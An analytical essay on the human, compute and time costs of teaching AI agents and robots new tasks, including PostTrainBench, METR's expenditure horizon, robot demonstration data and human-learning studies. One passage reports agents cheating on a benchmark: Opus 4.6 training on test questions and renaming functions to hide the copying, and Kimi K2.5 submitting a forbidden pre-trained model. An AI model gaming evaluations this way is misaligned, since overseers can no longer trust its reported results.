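Human effort per environment could rise or fall. Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, argues in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* that developers should pay for better tasks because they use so much computation on each one. According to 虎嗅网, Chinese buyers have begun to calculate their returns and test whether a batch of data improves the model, and some have blacklisted suppliers. ChinaTalk expects environments to lose value as models improve, since developers can eventually ask a model such as GPT-6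 Astra to make them, replacing human hours with compute.

### Whether the training carries over

How to divide these costs among tasks depends on what a model learns in an environment. A $300,000 copy of Slack costs $300 per task if training in it helps with 1,000 tasks, but $30,000 per task if it helps with only ten.

*ARC-AGI-3* makes the pessimistic case that today's reasoning models can automate work in a field only if their earlier training covers the field well and the field offers an exact way to check answers. Models therefore remain "bound to task-specific training", even though they now absorb reasoning about the tasks instead of the answers. On this view, automation will spread field by field, as companies find it worth paying for the data and graders.

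The way developers buy environments gives this view some support. ChinaTalk says that when a model suddenly works well in Slack or Google Docs, its developer has trained it there. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that mathematics tasks were easy to make but transferred less well to other abilities. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that "every job in the economy" will need its own reliable agent, though he has an obvious interest in that being true.

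However, Astra's success on the foundation's own games suggests that something it had learnt from other tasks carried over, unless OpenAI trained it on imitations of those games. Another of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks to be similar and to draw on common skills, which would make little sense if training on one task didn't help with others.

The foundation draws too strong a contrast with people when it says their reasoning is not bound by what they know of a field. A bookkeeper who knows no chemistry will reason badly about a chemical plant. It is more useful to ask how far training carries over to other tasks. Practice on a hundred spreadsheet tasks very likely helps with the next spreadsheet task and probably with some accounting software, but it may not help with negotiating with a late payer. Interview remarks can't establish how quickly the benefit shrinks as tasks become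 less similar, but a developer could measure this by training a model on copies of 20 office programs and recording how many human hours it then takes to reach the success threshold on five others, compared with the same model without that training.

### Robots and the people who show them what to do

Robotics developers come closer to such a measurement because they report how much demonstration a robot needs for each new task. In a typical demonstration, a person guides the robot's arms through the job while it records what it sees and does. An hour of recording is therefore both an hour of human effort and an hour of practice for the robot. If the robot then practises by itself, its hours of practice exceed the hours of human effort.

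The figures below all come from the developers themselves, Generalist AI and Physical Intelligence, two American companies that build general-purpose models for robots.

| Model | Human work on the new task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | About one hour of robot data | 99% on average |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds | 59% on average over 10 simple tasks |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50 demonstrations, 5 minutes in all | 83% on average |
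| π0.7 | No folding data for this robot | 80% at folding T-shirts |
| π0.7 | Half an hour of rewording instructions | 95% in an air-fryer experiment, up from 5% |

GEN-1's figures come from The Robot Report, which also reports that earlier models achieved 64% on the same tasks. In Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the model learnt from the single demonstration in context, and from the 50 demonstrations through brief fine-tuning. Generalist describes these tasks as simple and short. The three GEN results therefore don't form one learning curve, and they don't show that going from 83% to 99% takes 55 more minutes. Recording five minutes of demonstrations also takes more than five minutes of work, since somebody has to reset the task between attempts, for example by putting the lid back on a jar.

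The T-shirt result is good evidence that training on some robots can carry over to another. The Decoder reports that Physical Intelligence had collected no folding data for the two-armed industrial robot used in the test, so π0.7 had to adapt what it had learnt on others. It did about as well as experienced human operators did when they first tried to fold shirts by controlling that robot. One π0.7 model also matched earlier models that the company had trained separately for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. *π0.7* (2026), the paper on the model, reports tests on several types of robot.

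A task learned without demonstrations can also take human work. Physical Intelligence gathered no demonstrations of certain tasks with kitchen appliances, and instead coached π0.7 through them in words. BusinessGhana reports that the robot failed 19 times in 20 with an air fryer until the team found a better way to explain the job. Counting only demonstrations would put the human effort at zero, but the rewording took half an hour. That is still very little, though it was done by someone who knew the model well, and a restaurant's own staff might have needed longer. If a person has to talk the robot through the job every time, the coaching belongs under u, where the effort per job never falls.

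The low figures for each task depend on much shared work. Generalist AI trained GEN-1 on over half a million hours of physical interaction before it saw any of these tasks. *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?*, in The Daily Upside, reports that the company collected such data by sending thousands of wearable grippers to people around the world, who wore them while fastening zip ties or opening bags of chips. At 2,000 hours a year, half a million hours is 250 years of full-time work. Spread over 1,000 tasks, that is 500 hours per task, far more than the single hour of robot data. The shared work would fall to one hour per task only once the model had learnt 500,000 tasks.

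Preparing a robot for a customer also takes human work beyond the demonstrations. According to Sacra, Generalist first works out with the customer which job the robot should do, then recreates that job at Generalist's own site with the customer's parts and standards. Once the robot is working, people may have to intervene when it runs into trouble. One company that packs orders with Physical Intelligence's models employs a remote team to do this, and says that better models have made the team's work less tiring.

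Suppose a robot packs 1,000 boxes a day, and each failure takes someone two minutes to fix. At an 83% success rate, fixing failures takes 5 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is most of a full-time job. At 99%, it takes 20 minutes a day, so after three days people have spent an hour fixing failures, as long as they spent giving demonstrations.

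## Counting compute and adding up the costs

Chip time can be priced by the hour, like a clerk's time, so a forecaster can add the cost of the computation used in learning a task to the wages and see which way of teaching the agent is cheapest.

### From tokens to dollars

Language models read and write in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To process a token, a model multiplies numbers by its weights and adds up the products, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. Training on a token takes about six, because the algorithm also has to work out how much each weight contributed to the error. If N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens, the usual approximations are

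$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Reinforcement learning takes about 8ND, since the model first generates an attempt and then trains on it. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, and for these models N counts only the weights used. The formulas leave out the extra compute that very long inputs require.

Suppose the plumbing supplier's agent uses 100 billion weights per token, and an invoice with its delivery note and price list takes 4,000 tokens. A chip rents for $3 an hour. It performs 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, but only 100 trillion when generating text, because generation leaves more of its capacity idle.

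| Way of learning | Tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 6,000 invoices, once through | 24 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 10 | $30 |
| Simulated practice on 500,000 invoices | 2 billion | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 1,944 | $5,800 |
| Reasoning about 30 invoices, at 200,000 tokens each | 6 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | $10 |

The costs of fine-tuning and simulated practice are close to the $40 and $6,000 in the earlier invoicing table. In that table, the agent that learns from instructions costs $90 because it uses six million tokens, and a firm that rents a model pays the developer's price of $15 per million tokens rather than the cost of the chips.

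Reasoning is part of the learning cost only until the agent reaches the success threshold. If the agent still needs 200,000 tokens for every invoice after that, the $3 the firm pays per invoice is a running cost, like the clerk's time for checking.

The count should also include computation spent on failed runs. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours and one chip to teach a small model to write Python. It began training on 203,178 examples, but the run hit a time limit after 5 hours and 43 minutes with 38% of the work done. The agent then cut the examples to 20,000, finished a run, and tried again with 30,000. The small model went from solving none of the test problems to solving 37.3%. The failed run took up about 60% of the session's 9 hours and 20 minutes, so counting only the final run would leave out most of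 the compute.

### Why elapsed time needs its own entry

The 1,944 chip-hours of simulated practice would take 81 days on one chip, or about two hours on 1,000 chips if the work divides perfectly. The compute costs $5,800 either way, so the firm can't tell from the cost how long it will have to wait.

More chips shorten the wait only while there is work to divide among them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found that agents doing machine-learning research spent money on their own reasoning about twice as fast when they could run experiments in parallel on a cluster, because they no longer waited for one experiment to finish before starting the next. Extra time doesn't always help either. In Rank and colleagues' test, Opus 4.5 stopped improving its models after about five hours, and when the team allowed 20 hours, agents often quit before using ten.

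Practice in the physical world is harder to speed up. If a delivery company wants an agent to practise for a million miles on real roads, and each van covers 200 miles a day, the practice will take 5,000 van-days, or 50 days with 100 vans. But the company can't rent 100 vans and safety drivers for an afternoon as it can rent chips, and if the agent misjudges a junction, it will make the same mistake in all 100 vans that day. The agent would also have to wait for winter to practise driving on ice.

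Waiting for customers to respond can take even longer. If the plumbing supplier wants its agent to learn which reminders persuade late payers to pay, the agent has to send a reminder and wait perhaps 30 days for the result. If it needs five rounds of trying, waiting and adjusting, it will take 150 days to learn. Sending more reminders in each round gives it better evidence but doesn't shorten the wait.

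### Gleave's three ways to produce a skill

Gleave, who judged a system by what its skill costs to produce, distinguished three ways of producing one.

| Way of producing the skill | Human time | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Copying weights from a parent system that already has it | Almost none | Little |
| Training by other AI systems | Almost none | Much |
| Training led by people | Much | Much |

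Copying takes little time or compute. A model with 4 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, is an 8-gigabyte file, which a firm can download in minutes. But copying can't create a new skill, so a parent model must first learn it by one of the other two routes.

Gleave argued that copying and AI-led training become hard to tell apart when compute is abundant. They differ only in how much compute they use, he said, and a buyer who pays almost nothing for compute has no reason to care which one produced the system. Ngo replied that the agent's own practice still matters for tasks that nobody can simulate. AI-led training was mostly hypothetical when they had this exchange in 2020, but it now exists, and researchers have measured its price.

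### Agents that train other models

In *PostTrainBench*, an agent tries to improve a small *base model*'s score on a test. A base model has learnt to predict text but not to follow instructions. The agent gets internet access and ten hours on one H100, an AI chip, but no starter code, training data or human help. The benchmark uses four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, and seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, the use of software tools, creative writing and health advice. Another language model checks each session for cheating, and a session that fails gets the base model's original score.

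The scores below are weighted averages over all 28 pairs of model and test, with more weight on tests where the developers' own training had raised scores least. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports the GPT-5.6 Sol figure and introduces the system in the row below it.

| What produced the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 7.5% |
| No further training, but worked examples in the input | 18.1% |
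| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer, built on the model GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| The developers' own training, led by people | 51.1% |

Putting a few worked examples in the input raises a base model's score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training, so the early agents could have achieved some of their gains without using compute for training. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily, because base models often know the answer but give it in the wrong format. They expected that approaching 50% would take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning or copying the behaviour of stronger models. The best systems now score above the level expected to be easy, but still well below the human teams.

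Results varied widely around the average. Models that GPT-5.6 Sol trained to use software tools averaged 94.4%, compared with 85.0% for the developers' versions. Those it trained for competition mathematics averaged 7.5%, compared with 29.2%. The comparison also favours the agents, because each of their models had to do well on only one test, while the developers were making general assistants. But a firm with one job to fill wants a specialist like those the agents were making. The agents used general skills to train these specialists, which blurs Ngo's distinction, because a general agent that meets a new task could train a narrow system to do it.

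A specialist of this kind is cheap. Rank and colleagues put chip rental at up to $30 per pair. Fees for using Opus 4.6 were $600 to $750 per run. If a run covers all 28 pairs, as seems likely from the $4.62 fee for the Opus 4.5 session, the fees are $21 to $27 per pair. The total is then at most $57 per pair, the same as about 23 minutes of an engineer's time at $150 an hour.

Human time is close to zero only because the agents used work that other people had already done. Experts had written the tests that served as graders, and the agents downloaded training data that others had collected. Agents also benefit from human know-how. *AutoTrainess* (2026) packages human experience of planning, preparing data, training and evaluating as reusable skills for an agent, and GPT-5.4 scored 26.9% with these skills, up from 19.0% without them. TrainExplorer draws on a library of more than 300 research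 papers. All of this work is shared, but a firm whose task has no grader would have to build one before an agent could start.

Someone might also have to watch the agent. The check for cheating flagged Opus 4.6 in 12 of its 84 sessions, mostly for training on the test questions or near-copies of them. In one case, the agent renamed functions in a way that disguised the copying. A model that has memorised the test may be useless on real work, so whoever commissioned it needs either a test the agent can't see or time to inspect what the agent did.

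After several failed attempts at training, another agent, Kimi K2.5, submitted the developer's finished model instead of its own. In Gleave's terms, it gave up on AI-led training and copied a parent. The rules forbade this because the test was meant to measure training, but a business would have been glad to get the better model for free.

### Whether cheap compute removes the difference

For a task with a grader and plenty of data, these results support Gleave's view. Copying costs a few cents and AI-led training costs about $50, while a week of a person's work at $150 an hour costs $6,000. If computation became ten times cheaper, the gap between copying and AI-led training would shrink to about $5, too little to affect which one people chose. The two would still differ in quality on tasks like competition mathematics, where the models that agents train are much worse than the ones available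 to copy.

Chasing late payers is different. Suppose an agent needs to see the results of 2,000 reminders before it reaches the owner's standard, and the supplier sends 100 a month. Learning would take 20 months, even if computation were free. A copy of an agent that has already learnt the job at a similar firm could start today. In this case, copying is very easy to distinguish from AI-led training. As Ngo said, the difference is the agent's own practice.

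Gleave could reply that a language model can play the late payer, so computation can provide the practice. That would work to the extent that the simulated customers behave like real ones. The supplier could test this by training one agent on simulated customers first, then comparing how many real reminders it needs with how many an agent without that training needs. If the number falls from 2,000 to 1,900, the simulation saved one month of real practice. If it falls to 50, the simulation replaced most of the practice.

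The disagreement is therefore more about tasks than about principles. A forecaster can rely on price alone for a task that people can simulate and grade, but for other tasks the forecaster also needs to know how many practice attempts the agent needs and how long they take.

### The budget at which people become the better buy

Rank and colleagues fixed the agents' time and measured what they produced. Another approach is to vary the budget and measure how much of it an agent can use well. In July 2026, METR proposed a measure for this called the *expenditure horizon*, the largest budget at which an agent still achieves at least as much as people would with the same money. The measure is based on earlier research in which agents did better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones.

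METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. A faster training method is a lasting improvement that others can use, so the contest is a small version of AI companies' work to make their models cheaper to train.

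To find out what people's progress costs, METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants. The contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 142 hours and cut the time by 9.8%, which is roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion, then raised those estimates by 58% because they were too low compared with the contestants' own figures, where those were available. From the two sources together, METR estimated about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

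Six AI models then worked alone on the contest, starting from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on its reasoning and experiments. Their horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

Training time varies a little from run to run, and the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models made real improvements. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speed-up of about 1.5% and a horizon of $3,300, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1% and $2,300. At METR's rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a 4% speed-up.

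The contest's maintainer reviewed these two models' changes. He liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how data reaches the chips, which it found by studying where the time went. He would have rejected other changes as brittle, such as stopping as soon as the model reached the target. He estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to keep. That leaves speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%, or about $2,250 and $1,250 worth of human work.

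### How far to trust the horizon

The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost, which is the weakest part of the calculation. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher estimate.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models switch order in the first row, and Opus 4.8's horizon varies by a factor of 120 across the table. No agent spent as much as $14,400, so using that figure means assuming that little would have changed if the run had continued.

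METR thinks it has probably underestimated the human cost, and its interviews support this. One contestant said he spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which he did not assign to any record. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours per record that the two contestants reported for the six records. Counting those hours would roughly double the cost of his work and lengthen the agents' horizons. METR also left out the few thousand dollars that each contestant's experiments cost.

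The agents' side of the comparison is also uncertain. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, because the agents had 32 chips available throughout and probably used them wastefully. A better harness would reduce the cost, but METR doubts it would improve the final speed-up much, since the agents mostly ran out of good ideas. They also had less left to find than people did earlier, because the starting record already included some work by AI. METR published its results before GPT-6 Astra came out. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* calls the early results underwhelming but adds that the newest models could change that.

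Even if an agent's horizon is $3,300, a firm may save money by hiring a person well before it has spent that much on the agent. Suppose an agent finds a 1% speed-up for its first $500 and then needs another $2,750 to find 0.3% more. At $2,500 for each 1%, a person would also achieve 1.3% for $3,250, so that is the agent's horizon. But the firm would save $2,000 by stopping the agent at $500 and paying a person $750 to find the remaining 0.3%.

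The horizon will also stop working as a measure if agents improve enough. In a second note on such measures, METR points out that when an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the horizon has no finite value. A forecaster can then compare how much people and the agent each cost to reach the same result. If a 1% speed-up costs $2,500 with people and $500 with an agent, the agent is five times cheaper, and this ratio is still meaningful when the agent is 500 times cheaper.

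### Adding up the entries

The learning cost of one task, in money, is

$$L = wH + qA + C$$

where H is the hours of human work, w is the hourly wage, A is the number of practice attempts, q is the average cost of an attempt apart from computation, and C is the cost of compute. In a simulation q is close to zero. On the job it includes whatever the agent breaks.

The earlier comparison of three ways to teach invoicing did not rank them by cost, because the order depended on the wage. If the accounts office pays $40 an hour, fine-tuning costs $12,040, including 300 hours of labelling. Simulated practice costs $6,600 and written instructions cost $690, each including 15 hours of work. If the agent given written instructions also sends nine wrong bills while practising on 30 invoices, and each costs $20 to correct, q is $6 and the total for written instructions rises to $870.

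Instructions are the cheapest method at any realistic wage. Fine-tuning, which requires staff to label old invoices, is cheaper than simulated practice on half a million invoices only when the wage is below about $21 an hour. A tenfold fall in the price of compute would cut the cost of simulated practice to $1,200 but barely change the cost of fine-tuning.

When training can fail, the total cost should include failed attempts. METR's note on measures describes *cost-of-pass*, which is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an AI-led training session costs $57 and one in four meets the threshold, a firm should expect to pay $228 for a model that works. This estimate assumes that every session has the same chance of success and that the firm can tell which one succeeded, so it also depends on a grader.

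The formula does not include elapsed time, but a firm can estimate how much money it loses by waiting. A supplier that would save $2 on each of its 1,500 invoices a year loses $1,500 if the system arrives six months late.

### The break-even rule

Learning is worth paying for if the task comes up often enough:

$$\text{uses needed} = \frac{\text{learning cost}}{\text{saving per use}}$$

The saving per use is what the firm used to pay for the work, minus what it now pays each time for compute, checking and mistakes.

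Suppose processing an invoice takes $5 of a clerk's time. A narrow system, built only for invoicing, costs $100,000 to prepare and then almost nothing to run, so it saves about $5 per invoice. A general agent costs $250 to set up, but its reasoning costs $3 per invoice, so it saves only $2. The narrow system breaks even after 100,000 / 5 = 20,000 invoices, and the general agent after 250 / 2 = 125.

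After 20,000 invoices, the narrow system has only just paid for itself, while the general agent has saved $39,750. The narrow system starts $99,750 behind but saves $3 more per invoice, so it becomes the better buy only after 99,750 / 3 = 33,250 invoices.

| Invoices | Net saving, narrow system | Net saving, general agent |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | −$99,375 | $0 |
| 1,500 | −$92,500 | $2,750 |
| 20,000 | $0 | $39,750 |
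| 33,250 | $66,250 | $66,250 |
| 100,000 | $400,000 | $199,750 |

At 1,500 invoices a year, the supplier would reach 33,250 in about 22 years. Its discounts, tax rates and ledger won't stay the same for that long. If a change forces the firm to prepare the narrow system again from scratch, the count restarts, so the narrow system is the better choice only for work that stays the same through 33,250 uses.

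The result is very sensitive to the price of reasoning, because the general agent reasons through every invoice and the narrow system does not. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the general agent would spend 30 cents an invoice and save $4.70. The narrow system would then save only 30 cents more per invoice, and would need 332,500 invoices to catch up unless its preparation also became cheaper.

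### When many users share one skill

The software company that serves 500 similar suppliers could build the narrow system once and copy it to all of them, so the supplier doesn't have to pay the whole $100,000 itself. Together the 500 suppliers send 3,000 invoices a day, so they pass 20,000 invoices in seven working days and 33,250 in twelve.

That assumes the copies work everywhere without changes, which they won't if each firm has its own discounts and ledger. Suppose it costs $1,000 to fit the narrow system to each firm. The general agent's $250 also has to be paid at each firm, since it goes on learning local rules. If K firms share the preparation, each bears 100,000/K + 1,000 dollars, and the number of invoices per firm at which the narrow system overtakes the general agent is

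$$\frac{100{,}000/K + 1{,}000 - 250}{3}$$

| Firms sharing the system | Cost per firm | Invoices per firm before it overtakes the general agent | Time at 1,500 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $101,000 | 33,584 | 22 years |
| 10 | $11,000 | 3,584 | 2.4 years |
| 50 | $3,000 | 917 | 7 months |
| 500 | $1,200 | 317 | 11 weeks |

Copying can therefore make a narrow system cheaper even for a small firm, if enough other firms have nearly the same task. But fitting the system to each firm would still cost $1,000. Even with a million customers, the system would have to process 250 invoices at each firm before it became cheaper than the general agent.

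Copies also share the original's faults. If the narrow system rounds tax incorrectly, 500 firms send out wrong bills at the same time, though the software company has to find and fix the fault only once. A supplier that does business unlike any other remains in the first row of the table, where the general agent is cheaper for 22 years.

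## Comparing the agent with a human learner

If the plumbing supplier's owner hired a person instead, that person would also have to learn the discounts and the ledger. Suppose a bookkeeper with ten years' experience reaches 95% accuracy after 40 invoices, and a school leaver after 500. Agent B needs 400, so it learns more slowly than the bookkeeper but faster than the school leaver. The claim that it learns "as fast as a human" therefore means little unless we know which people it is being compared with and what they already knew.

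An agent's failures usually count against it, so leaving out people who fail makes people look like faster learners than they are. Suppose the owner takes on five school leavers. Three reach her standard after an average of 500 invoices, and two give up after 300 each. The five have used 2,100 invoices to produce three trained clerks, which is 700 per clerk rather than 500.

### The ARC-AGI-3 human study

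ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public on its unfamiliar video games at a centre in San Francisco, though *ARC-AGI-3* gives the number of participants as 486. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and players had one attempt at each game. Each player received about $130, plus $5 for every game solved. Players got the same prompt as the models, and nobody told them that the test had anything to do with AI.

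ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans", meaning that at least two people finished every level of each game. Some results from the public games show that a typical person can't necessarily solve them all.

| Game | Players | Players who finished every level |
|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 |
| tu93 | 13 | 9 |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 |
| All 25 public games | 342 attempts | 145 |

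Players succeeded in 42% of attempts. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished. The private games, which are used for models' official scores, are harder for people too, so the human success rate on them is probably lower.

The success rate partly measures patience, even though the foundation excluded a few people who rushed through games with little effort. On bp35, ten of the 14 players got through at least six of the nine levels, so most had clearly learnt something. The time limit explains few of the failures. The testers asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30, but the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. With $5 on offer for each game, a player who was stuck had a good reason to move on to an easier one.

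Two other features of the study affect the comparison in opposite directions. Players tried about nine games per session, so by the last one they had more than an hour's practice at this type of game, while a model presumably starts each game with no record of the others. But players earned money for solving games, not for using few actions, so their action counts may be higher than they could have been.

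### Whose pace sets the standard

ARC Prize changed its human baseline from the second-best player on each level to the median player. It had found at least one level where an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest route, and under the old baseline one such choice could largely determine a score.

The median covers only people who finished the level. If four or five finished, the baseline is the third-fastest. If two or three finished, it is the second-fastest, as it was under the old rule. The change therefore did not affect the last levels of bp35 and the four other public games that only two or three people completed.

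The change barely moved scores, but the best models then scored below 1%, so they had finished few levels that a new baseline could affect. The change can matter much more for a model that finishes most levels. Suppose the median player takes 1.5 times as many actions as the second-best player, and an agent matches the median player on every level. The agent would score 100% under the new rule and 44% under the old one.

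The baseline is still demanding because it excludes the people who failed. Suppose ten people try a level. Four finish, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions, and the other six give up. The baseline is 40 actions, so an agent that takes 45 scores (40/45)², or 79%. The agent did better than seven of the ten people, although its score sounds a little worse than human. A forecaster who wants to know how an agent compares with ordinary staff would learn more from its rank among everyone who tried.

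### What people bring to a new game

People who have never seen a game before still know a lot that helps them play it. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this knowledge helps. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, collects a key and reaches a door. They then redrew it so that familiar visual cues no longer helped, but kept the layout and the shortest route the same. A new group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

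| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Plain coloured blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 minutes |
| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
| Coloured blocks everywhere, so that objects don't stand out | 7.7 minutes |
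| All of these kinds of visual cue removed | 20 minutes |

People saved time by knowing what a key is for, but they saved more by expecting, more generally, that anything that stands out is worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. In a version without the cues for any of this, people took 11 times as long, died about 40 times on average and moved almost at random. So many quit before finishing that the team raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The 20-minute figure therefore probably understates how hard this version was.

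Dubey and colleagues also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones. The agent needed about 4 million either way, since it had never learnt what a ladder looks like. People therefore needed about 1,300 times fewer key presses than the agent with the normal pictures, and about 600 times fewer with the unfamiliar ones. If removing every visual cue made people 11 times slower in this game too, they would still need about 120 times fewer key presses than the agent.

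The human players' remaining advantage isn't necessarily evidence that they have a better way of learning. They still knew that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left, and that games have goals. The agent was also a 2017 design, and agents such as EfficientZero have since learnt other games with far less practice. The 2017 agent did start with some assumptions. It took nearly twice as long when similar objects no longer looked alike, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in assumption that similar things look alike.

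Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. This ended the game, so they missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### The first 15 minutes of Atari

In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues recorded how people learn Atari games they haven't played before. They chose four games, two at which people beat DDQN (an improved version of DQN) and two at which DDQN beats people. In all four, people took only a few minutes to pass the score DDQN had reached after 115 hours of play. In three of the four, they reached the "expert" human score within 15 minutes.

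That expert was the game tester DeepMind employed for the original DQN experiments, who practised each game for two hours. In papers on Atari agents, "human level" often means the level this one person reached after those two hours. The comparison somewhat favoured the new players, because Tsividis and colleagues plotted each player's best score so far, whereas the tester's score was an average over many rounds.

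The team then tried to find out why people so quickly learn Frostbite, one of the games, in which the player jumps between ice floes and builds an igloo. They gave each group of players different help before the first round.

| Condition | Average score in the first round |
|---|---|
| Normal game | 356 |
| Birds, fish and other animals blurred | 417 |
| Instruction manual beforehand | 1,848 |
| Video of a competent player beforehand | 1,144 |

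The difference between the normal and blurred games could easily be due to chance. That result seems to conflict with Dubey and colleagues' finding that people took more than twice as long when plain blocks replaced familiar objects. However, the blurring left the water, ice floes and igloo recognisable, and knowing about real birds is little use in a game where a bird can push a person backwards. Recognising a key and a door is more useful, because the player can infer what to do and in what order.

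The manual and the video matter more for measuring the effort that learning takes. People who watched the 86-second video reached about the same level as others did after five minutes of play. Someone had to write the manual or record the game, so that person's effort replaced the learner's practice. A comparison between an agent and a new clerk should therefore use the same instructions for both, or account for the difference in instructions.

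### Whether to charge for evolution and childhood

A person who starts a new job has already lived for about two decades, with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Ngo treats both evolution and childhood as training on other tasks. Neither included invoicing, so a clerk who learns it in a week is generalising in Ngo's sense.

A comparison should count prior learning the same way for both learners. Taylor and Stone's target task time excludes the clerk's childhood and the model's pre-training, while their total time includes both. Counting the trillions of words in a model's pre-training but ignoring what a human adult has already learned makes the human look much better than either measure would.

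Treating the agent and the human learner alike doesn't explain why people learn quickly. People may start with useful knowledge, or they may have a better way of learning. The difference matters for forecasts because developers might supply missing knowledge with more training data, but someone would have to invent a missing method.

Evolution could have provided either. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe it as optimising the brain's initial state, which gives a newborn both reflexes and a greater capacity to learn. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* compares this with training a program to play Pac-Man, because in both cases an outer process gradually edits an inner algorithm. But the brain's algorithm keeps learning throughout life, so evolution is closer to the slow training that enabled AdA to adapt quickly than to training a model on web text.

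In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, whether evolution or childhood is the human equivalent of pre-training. Sutskever saw similarities but thought neither fully explained the difference between people and models. He said that a 15-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply.

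Sutskever's argument about evolution depends on how old a skill is. Our ancestors needed to see and move well for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have helped us a great deal with both. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because human vision is already good enough for driving by age five. But our distant ancestors didn't write computer programs, so if people also learn mathematics and coding quickly and reliably, he concluded, they may "have just better machine learning, period".

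One reply to Sutskever is that old knowledge can help with new skills. Platform games are as recent as programming, yet people took 11 times as long to finish one when Dubey and colleagues removed the familiar cues. The expectations that helped players most were also among the earliest to develop. By two months, infants expect objects to hold together, but they don't recognise individual objects quickly and accurately until 18 to 24 months. Programming may similarly draw on language and a sense of cause and effect. This weakens Sutskever's inference, though a platform game is only indirect evidence about coding.

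Another reply is that evolution may have produced the better way of learning. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which fit in 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador has suggested that this limit is why people learn quickly, because the genome can't store a ready-made response to everything. The laboratory calls the idea bold and hard to demonstrate. If Zador is right, people inherited a better method of learning, and Sutskever is also right that they have one.

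Sutskever told Patel that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Ten months later, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels when its harness preserved more of its reasoning. Sutskever's claim now needs at least an exception for small, unfamiliar games, unless OpenAI trained the model on similar ones. It may still hold for work that lasts for months and has no clear score.

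A direct test could start the count after both learners have finished their general education, which would avoid arguments over how to compare their earlier learning. Researchers could invent a programming language, give the same manual to experienced programmers and to a pre-trained model, and count the exercises each needs to reach a set standard. Testing both again a month later would show how much each had retained.

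### How many words a child hears

We can roughly estimate how much language a child hears. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that children hear between 2 and 7 million words a year and learn language from fewer than 100 million. Large language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words. Even at 7 million words a year, a child would need about 143,000 years to hear a trillion words.

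The competition allows entrants to train their models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. In the first round, in 2023, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. The tests concentrated on grammar and language understanding, so the results are good evidence that a network can learn those from roughly the amount of language a child gets, but little evidence about learning subjects such as law or chemistry.

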